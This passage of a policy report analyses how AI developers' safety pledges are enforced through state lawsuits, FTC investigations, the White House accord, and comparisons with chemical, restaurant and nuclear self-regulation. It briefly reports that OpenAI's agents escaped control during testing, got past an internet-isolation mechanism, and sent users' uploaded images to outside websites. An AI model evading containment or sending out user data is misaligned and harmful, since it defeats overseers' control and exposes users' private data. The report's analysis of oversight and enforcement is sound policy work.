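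Bonta's office sued about four months after the attack, which is quick for a case of this kind. OpenAI had released Astra in the meantime.

### Promising less once promises bind

A law that punishes developers for breaking their own rules gives them a reason to write weaker rules. The Midas Project argues that Anthropic did this. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for legal purposes. The Midas Project describes it as much thinner than Anthropic's main safety policy, because it defines tiers of risk but doesn't attach binding safeguards to them. The main policy remained voluntary, and two months later Anthropic removed that policy's pledge to pause.

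OpenAI also keeps two documents, one voluntary and one legal. In announcing the new framework, OpenAI wrote that its voluntary Preparedness Framework includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". But the legal document links its tiers to safeguards, and it covers loss of control, which the voluntary one doesn't. This extra detail gave the Midas Project specific commitments that it could accuse OpenAI of breaking. A lawyer comparing the two cases would probably advise the next developer to copy Anthropic.

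Even an honest company has this incentive. If a company doing its best has a 5 percent chance of accidentally missing each duty in a given year, a framework with 20 specific duties gives it a 64 percent chance of missing at least one. With three duties, the chance is 14 percent. Under a detailed pledge, a lapse like Anthropic's three-day delay in finishing a round of tests in 2024 counts as a breach.

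Anthropic's stronger main policy is voluntary, but SB 53 also covers misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The company could therefore break the law by claiming to follow the policy when it doesn't, though it is free to weaken the policy openly.

Legislators could reduce the incentive by setting minimum standards. The Midas Project favours this and warns that audits won't help much if the rules are weak, since an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance document. It also reports the opposing view of Dean Ball, a policy analyst, that the technology is changing too fast for officials to define the best standards. Both points have some force. A law could set a few basic requirements, such as publishing the result for every risk category, and leave the choice of tests to specialists.

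### Safety claims as deception

Bonta's suit uses OpenAI's words against it in another way, alleging that the company misled its customers and the public by assuring them that it tested experimental models under strict control with constant oversight. The suit also accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its internal policies and, in the weeks before the attack, ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI replied that it has improved safety since the summer, according to *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026).

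No court has ruled on these allegations, but the complaint also shows how much an investigation can reveal. It states that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But it also accuses the company of withholding details about these incidents and answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. A subpoena gives investigators more access than a journalist or a voluntary inspector has, but a company can still delay them.

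Penalties under California's unfair competition law could be much larger than under SB 53. The law allows up to $2,500 per violation, and judges have some freedom in how they count violations. If a court counted each of 100,000 misled customers as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $250 million.

Private groups can use the same law, though they can't collect those penalties. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which three other nonprofits joined, seeks court orders against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX.

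The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the agency also confirmed that the investigation began in the summer and that it planned to request information from METR. The FTC hasn't disclosed which products it is examining or whether it suspects deception, unfairness or both, and an investigation isn't a finding of wrongdoing.

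To be deceptive, a claim must be likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, meaning something likely to affect the consumer's choices. Companies also need a reasonable basis for objective claims before making them, so specific safety claims are riskier than vague ones, as they are in a prospectus.

Deception law is hard to apply to some pledges. As with investors, a sincere change of mind usually isn't deception. A company could also argue that a pledge to guard its model weights wasn't material because it didn't affect customers' choice of chatbot. The FTC usually presumes that explicit claims are material, but the law focuses on consumers rather than the wider public.

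The FTC can find a practice unfair even if the company made no misleading statement. It must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had sent data to outside websites, including 53 images that ChatGPT users had uploaded. An incident like that is closer to the FTC's usual work than a failure to test a model for biological weapons risks, because it affects the company's own users.

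The FTC's interest in METR could also affect how willing developers are to allow inspections. If regulators can obtain an inspector's files, inspections become more useful to the public but riskier for a company with something to hide. Such a company can currently refuse inspections, but could not if they were compulsory.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the day before the FTC confirmed its investigation, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign the accord.

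The accord calls for four layers of control, which Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out in detail:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and should also ensure that models don't break into other systems in unintended ways.
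2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. The text contains no penalty for failing to do any of this. Its statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time is a very mild threat. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

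Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, pointed out that the companies had already adopted several of the accord's measures. For example, OpenAI had an internal mechanism to isolate its models from the internet, which its agents got past in July. So if the companies report in January that they have internal controls, that will be weak evidence that the accord changed anything.

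The original text had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some on 3 December at a meeting with the White House's AI task force. The table lists the dates given in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), along with a judgement of what outsiders will be able to check.

| Deadline | Commitment | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the company announces a team, but not how much power it has |
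| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if the company gives it, but probably not its access |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The whole commitment |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Little, unless the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check that the company is complying | Only what the company reports |

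No deadline had passed by 6 December, so it was too early to tell whether the companies would comply. Stan notes that the commitments remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor and then give the auditor very little to examine. Under the four layers, the auditor's findings also go to the board, with no requirement to publish them.

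The deadlines still improve on the accord's original text. Six companies now have the same obligations on the same dates, so anyone can see if one fails to announce a roadmap. A joint pledge also weakens the objection that a careful company just loses business to its rivals, at least for rivals that signed. The accord itself has no penalty, but a company that falsely told customers it had an independent auditor could face a deception case.

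An industry standards body might eventually give the auditors firmer standards to apply. In September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing one that would test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed modelling it on the body that oversees American stockbrokers.

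### Whether governments keep watching

Of the four tests for an audience, governments do best on the ability to detect a breach and to impose serious consequences for it. They are less reliable in caring about a breach and in looking far enough ahead to punish it.

The Biden administration's efforts show how quickly a government's interest can fade. Biden built on the companies' voluntary commitments with an executive order in October 2023, and in July 2024 the White House (2024) called the commitments "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation". In January 2025, Trump revoked several of Biden's AI directives, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. He couldn't cancel the companies' own promises, but the officials who had negotiated them were gone.

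A new administration may not care about the same pledges as the old one, and a developer that expects this will heavily discount the government's goodwill beyond the next election. An administration resembles a short-run player, but turnover alone doesn't weaken reputation. A restaurant's customers can change every night and still keep the owner honest, because tomorrow's customers will dislike bad food as much as tonight's.

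Policy can also change without an election. The same administration recommended no federal safety requirements in March, set up government review of new models before release in June, and arranged voluntary audits in September. A developer could reasonably be unsure how much the White House would value a good safety record a year from now.

State officials have been more consistent. In 2025, Bonta's office negotiated with OpenAI over its restructuring plan and secured concessions on prioritising safety, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). The following year, the same office investigated the company and sued it. A law such as SB 53 also stays in force when officials change, unless Congress overrides it. But the state sued in response to a spectacular accident. If officials usually act only after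 an accident, a developer that breaks a pledge without causing one has little to fear from them.

The federal government has also intervened in ways that may have had little to do with developers' safety records. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

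The choice of models suggests that the government gave more weight to a model's capability than to its developer's conduct. Anthropic had the best overall safety grade in the Future of Life Institute's index both before and after the order, yet the government treated it more harshly. Its dispute with the Pentagon is another possible explanation, since the government was already punishing the company for keeping limits on military use. Neither explanation gives a developer a reason to keep its safety pledges.

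If governments restrict models based only on their capabilities, they may discourage honest testing, since reporting a dangerous ability invites restrictions. Governments could avoid this by also considering the developer's record, for example by reviewing a model faster if its developer had kept its earlier pledges and let inspectors confirm it. Keeping a pledge would then help a developer release its next model sooner, which is worth far more to it than avoiding a $1 million fine.

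## Other industries: what happened to voluntary pledges

AI safety pledges are so recent that researchers have had little time to measure their effects. Companies in other industries have made similar pledges for decades, and some of those industries have much better data.

### Chemical companies after Bhopal

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Most Americans didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so the accident hurt the whole industry. The share of the public with an unfavourable view of the industry rose from 40 percent in 1980 to 58 percent in 1990, according to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

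The industry's American trade association responded in October 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to adopt six codes containing over 100 management practices. Like the looser AI pledges, the codes left companies a lot of discretion. One required "ongoing reduction" of waste but set no target, so a company could arguably comply by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress, and no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

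King and Lenox tested whether members cut their toxic emissions faster than non-members. American factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals, which gave the researchers data on 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of product.

Members were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began, and afterwards they improved more slowly, by about a tenth of a standard deviation a year. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant in an analysis that allowed for fixed differences between companies, so the programme may not have made its members worse, but none of the analyses found that it helped.

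After 1990, the yearly rate of reduction in toxicity-weighted emissions rose by about 11 percentage points among firms outside Responsible Care and by only about 2 among members. Without that comparison, the program would have looked like a success, because the industry as a whole cut these emissions by nearly half.

King and Lenox suggest that membership may have hidden poor performance. If both clean and dirty companies can join, outsiders can't use membership to tell them apart, and the dirty ones gain the most from joining. A careless AI developer could use its signature on the Seoul commitments in the same way. A more innocent possibility is that members reported their emissions more fully from the start, so they looked dirtier than they were and had less room to improve.

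### Adding outside auditors

The programme's managers tightened its rules after this criticism. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes a defender of Responsible Care as saying that it had replaced its old codes and added a security programme with outside verification. From 2005, every member had to obtain certification from an independent third party. King later wrote, citing a federal report, that his research with Lenox had a direct role in helping the programme "achieve its promise", according to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*

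Certification probably did not make the plants cleaner. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared members' emissions with those of other chemical plants before and after the change. They found no statistically significant effect on average. This may be because a certifier can approve a company's management system even if the company's emissions stay the same. The auditors that six AI companies have agreed to hire could likewise approve a sound procedure without making any model safer.

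Certification seems to have worked better for ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard that also requires independent verification. *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets*, a study of thousands of American factories, found that the standard attracted cleaner companies and that adopting it led to further improvement. Responsible Care was compulsory for every member of the trade association, but ISO certification was optional, so a clean company could use it to stand out. This may explain the different results.

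The trade association still publishes figures without a comparison group. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6 percent since 2017, but readers can't tell whether other chemical companies did better or worse.

### Grades in restaurant windows

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. Two months later, Los Angeles County, which already inspected restaurants, began issuing grade cards for them to put in their windows. An inspection score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, a score in the 80s a B, and a score in the 70s a C.

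Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), estimated the effects where restaurants had to display the card.

| Outcome | Comparison | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection scores | Earlier inspections, before the cards | Up 4.4 points (5.3%) |
| Revenue of A restaurants | Restaurants still waiting for a card, and earlier revenue | Up 5.7% |
| Revenue of B restaurants | As above | Up 0.7% |
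| Revenue of C restaurants | As above | Down 1% |
| Hospital admissions for food-related illness | The rest of California, and other digestive illnesses | Down 20% (disputed) |

Before restaurants displayed hygiene grade cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't respond to changes in its hygiene. Afterwards, an A was worth nearly $15,000 a year to the average restaurant. Hygiene scores also rose by 3.9 percent in cities where displaying the card was optional, although owners there may have expected it to become compulsory.

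By 2003, 83 percent of the county's restaurants had an A, up from 58 percent when the programme began, according to the Transparency Policy Project. Part of the rise in scores was probably due to lenient inspectors. Once the cards appeared, an unusually large number of restaurants scored exactly 90, and Jin and Leslie think that inspectors sometimes overlooked a violation to spare a restaurant a B. Sharp cut-offs create the same temptation in AI, where xAI's Grok 4.1 Thinking was one percentage point under the company's limit for lying.

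The cards may have had little to do with the fall in illness, which would otherwise be the best evidence that kitchens became cleaner. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that a huge salmonella outbreak, apparently caused mainly by contamination at one egg ranch, had struck Southern California a few years before the cards were introduced. As it faded, illness fell across the region. In 1998, the salmonella rate dropped by about 20 percent in Los Angeles and by 41 percent in neighbouring Orange County, which didn't grade its restaurants. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, where no county had changed its grading policy, they found a similar apparent effect.

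Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply with the same title, maintain that illness fell in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California. They accept that the difference from the rest of Southern California is insignificant, and suggest that the grades may have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. That is possible, but it is hard to see why the grades would have helped Orange County twice as much as Los Angeles. The end of the outbreak is a simpler explanation.

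Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. So there is good evidence that customers responded to the grades and that restaurants tried to earn better ones, but not that fewer people fell ill.

### Nuclear operators inspect one another

After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. They supported it because they recognised that one utility's conduct affected all the others, according to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*. (The NRC, or Nuclear Regulatory Commission, is the federal regulator.)

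The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has no legal authority over utilities, as GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991) noted, but it has other ways to apply pressure. Its inspection teams include staff from other utilities. According to a presentation published by CSIS, INPO's ratings affect insurance premiums, and its pressure can lead to a plant's shutdown. Some members challenged INPO in its first five years, and it emerged with more authority.

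INPO can also turn to the NRC. King and Lenox recount that INPO twice showed its assessment of a plant to the regulator, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. They quote the political scientist Joseph Rees, who called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, considers INPO a surprising success. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, cites a 1998 MIT analysis which found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. But every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, so there are no non-members for comparison, and government oversight also changed after Three Mile Island. INPO's results are more encouraging than Responsible Care's, but the evidence that the programme caused them is weaker.

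INPO's success can also make it tempting to weaken the regulator behind it. Camacho reports that the NRC's chair has defended plans for fewer inspections partly by arguing that the industry's own safety culture is strong. If fear of the NRC helps keep that culture strong, fewer inspections could undermine it.

### Which conditions matter

The table compares the three programmes with AI pledges.

| | Responsible Care, 1990s | Los Angeles grades | INPO | AI safety pledges |
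|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public signal | Membership, the same for all | A letter in the window | None, since grades are confidential | Scorecards based mostly on company documents |
| Customers who can punish a lapse | Few, since pollution mostly harms others | Many | Few | Some, but many safeguards protect other people |
| Shared blame for an accident | Strong | Weak | Strong | Probably strong |
| Sanction | Expulsion, never used | Lost sales, or closure in bad cases | Insurance costs, peer pressure and the NRC | Small fines, lawsuits and occasional lost customers |
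| Result | No faster improvement than non-members | Higher scores, disputed health effect | Apparently good, but no comparison group | Unclear |

The chemical and nuclear industries each started a programme because their companies shared blame, but shared blame didn't make the chemical companies improve faster. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect a shared reputation by changing how people see the industry rather than what the industry does.

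When customers are the enforcers, a simple public signal and repeat purchases both help. In their study of reputational incentives, Jin and Leslie found that the share of repeat customers in an area affected the strength of restaurants' incentives for hygiene, though posting grades still brought a significant improvement. INPO works without a public signal because its enforcers are insurers, other utilities' executives and the NRC. Someone who can hurt the company has to know how well it is performing, but that doesn't have to be the public.

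Los Angeles and INPO had a credible sanction, and this is the condition that best separates them from Responsible Care. The three programmes differ in too many other ways to prove that the sanction made the difference, but broader reviews point in the same direction. Flankova, Tashman and colleagues (2024), in *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?*, combined 103 studies of 23 programmes and concluded that the rigour of a programme's internal rules determines whether its members improve. *Motivating without Mandates* found that the most effective programmes depend on community pressure and the threat of regulation.

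Even the programmes that work tend to have modest effects. A review in Resources (2007) put them between zero and 28 percent, or between zero and 10 percent for energy programmes. The 28 percent must come from the US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme on toxic chemicals, since it was the only programme in the review unrelated to energy.

### Few developers, one reputation

AI has an advantage over the chemical industry because it has few leading developers. Suppose an accident would cost an industry $60 billion in lost trust, split equally among its companies. With 1,500 companies, roughly the number in King and Lenox's data, each would lose $40 million, while with six, each would lose $10 billion and have far more reason to be careful. The five that didn't cause the accident would lose $50 billion between them, so they would also have a strong reason to watch the sixth.

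Thorough inspection would also be easier for AI developers than for restaurants. Los Angeles needed about 75,000 restaurant inspections in 2003, whereas an inspectorate could station staff permanently at each leading AI developer.

AI developers don't want rivals to see their internal information, and Anthropic gave this reason for redacting much of METR's evidence. Keeping inspection reports confidential, as INPO does, could partly solve this problem. An independent inspector could give its findings to insurers and the government without showing them to competitors. The public would learn less, but developers would have less reason to hide embarrassing test results.

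Newcomers are harder to include. Dozens of organisations now want to build new kinds of reactor in the United States, but Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Some of the others may join later, but until they do, companies that haven't accepted the same scrutiny could cause an accident that discredits the whole industry. An AI start-up with no safety framework poses the same risk to developers that have one.

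### A prize, rare disasters and changing tests

An AI developer might gain much more by cutting corners than a restaurant does by neglecting its kitchen, which saves a little money but doesn't win it the whole local market. Nuclear operators also faced less competition than most companies because of regulation, and their safety work often paid for itself. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. AI developers get a similar return only from safety work that their own customers notice. A sanction strong enough for a nuclear operator may therefore be too weak for an AI developer.

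The worst harms that AI pledges are meant to prevent are also too rare to provide much evidence about whether the pledges work. Los Angeles County had between 309 and 431 hospital admissions for food-related illness each year, and economists still disagree about whether its restaurant hygiene grades reduced them. Suppose a safeguard halves a developer's yearly risk of a catastrophe from 2 percent to 1 percent. Six developers would need more than eight years to accumulate 50 company-years of experience. The chance of no catastrophe in that time would be 61 percent with the safeguard and 36 percent without it, so a clean record would be only weak evidence that the safeguard worked.

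Nuclear inspectors can learn from smaller failures, such as unexpected shutdowns, which happen more often than disasters. AI developers have smaller failures too, such as OpenAI's losses of control over its agents during testing. If every developer had to report such incidents, defined the same way, to an inspector, the inspector could compare companies without waiting for a disaster.

Such comparisons work only if the measure stays the same, and AI safety tests change almost every year. Los Angeles changed its restaurant scoring rules in July 1997, before it introduced the cards, and the average score jumped by about 8 points. Jin and Leslie assume that the kitchens were no cleaner. The jump was nearly twice as large as the effect they attributed to the cards, and they could separate the two only because they knew the date of each change and had data on thousands of restaurants. Nobody could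 do the same for AI, because there are only a handful of developers and the tests change with each generation of models. Graders could partly avoid this problem by asking the same few questions every year, such as whether a developer had delayed a model when its framework required it to.
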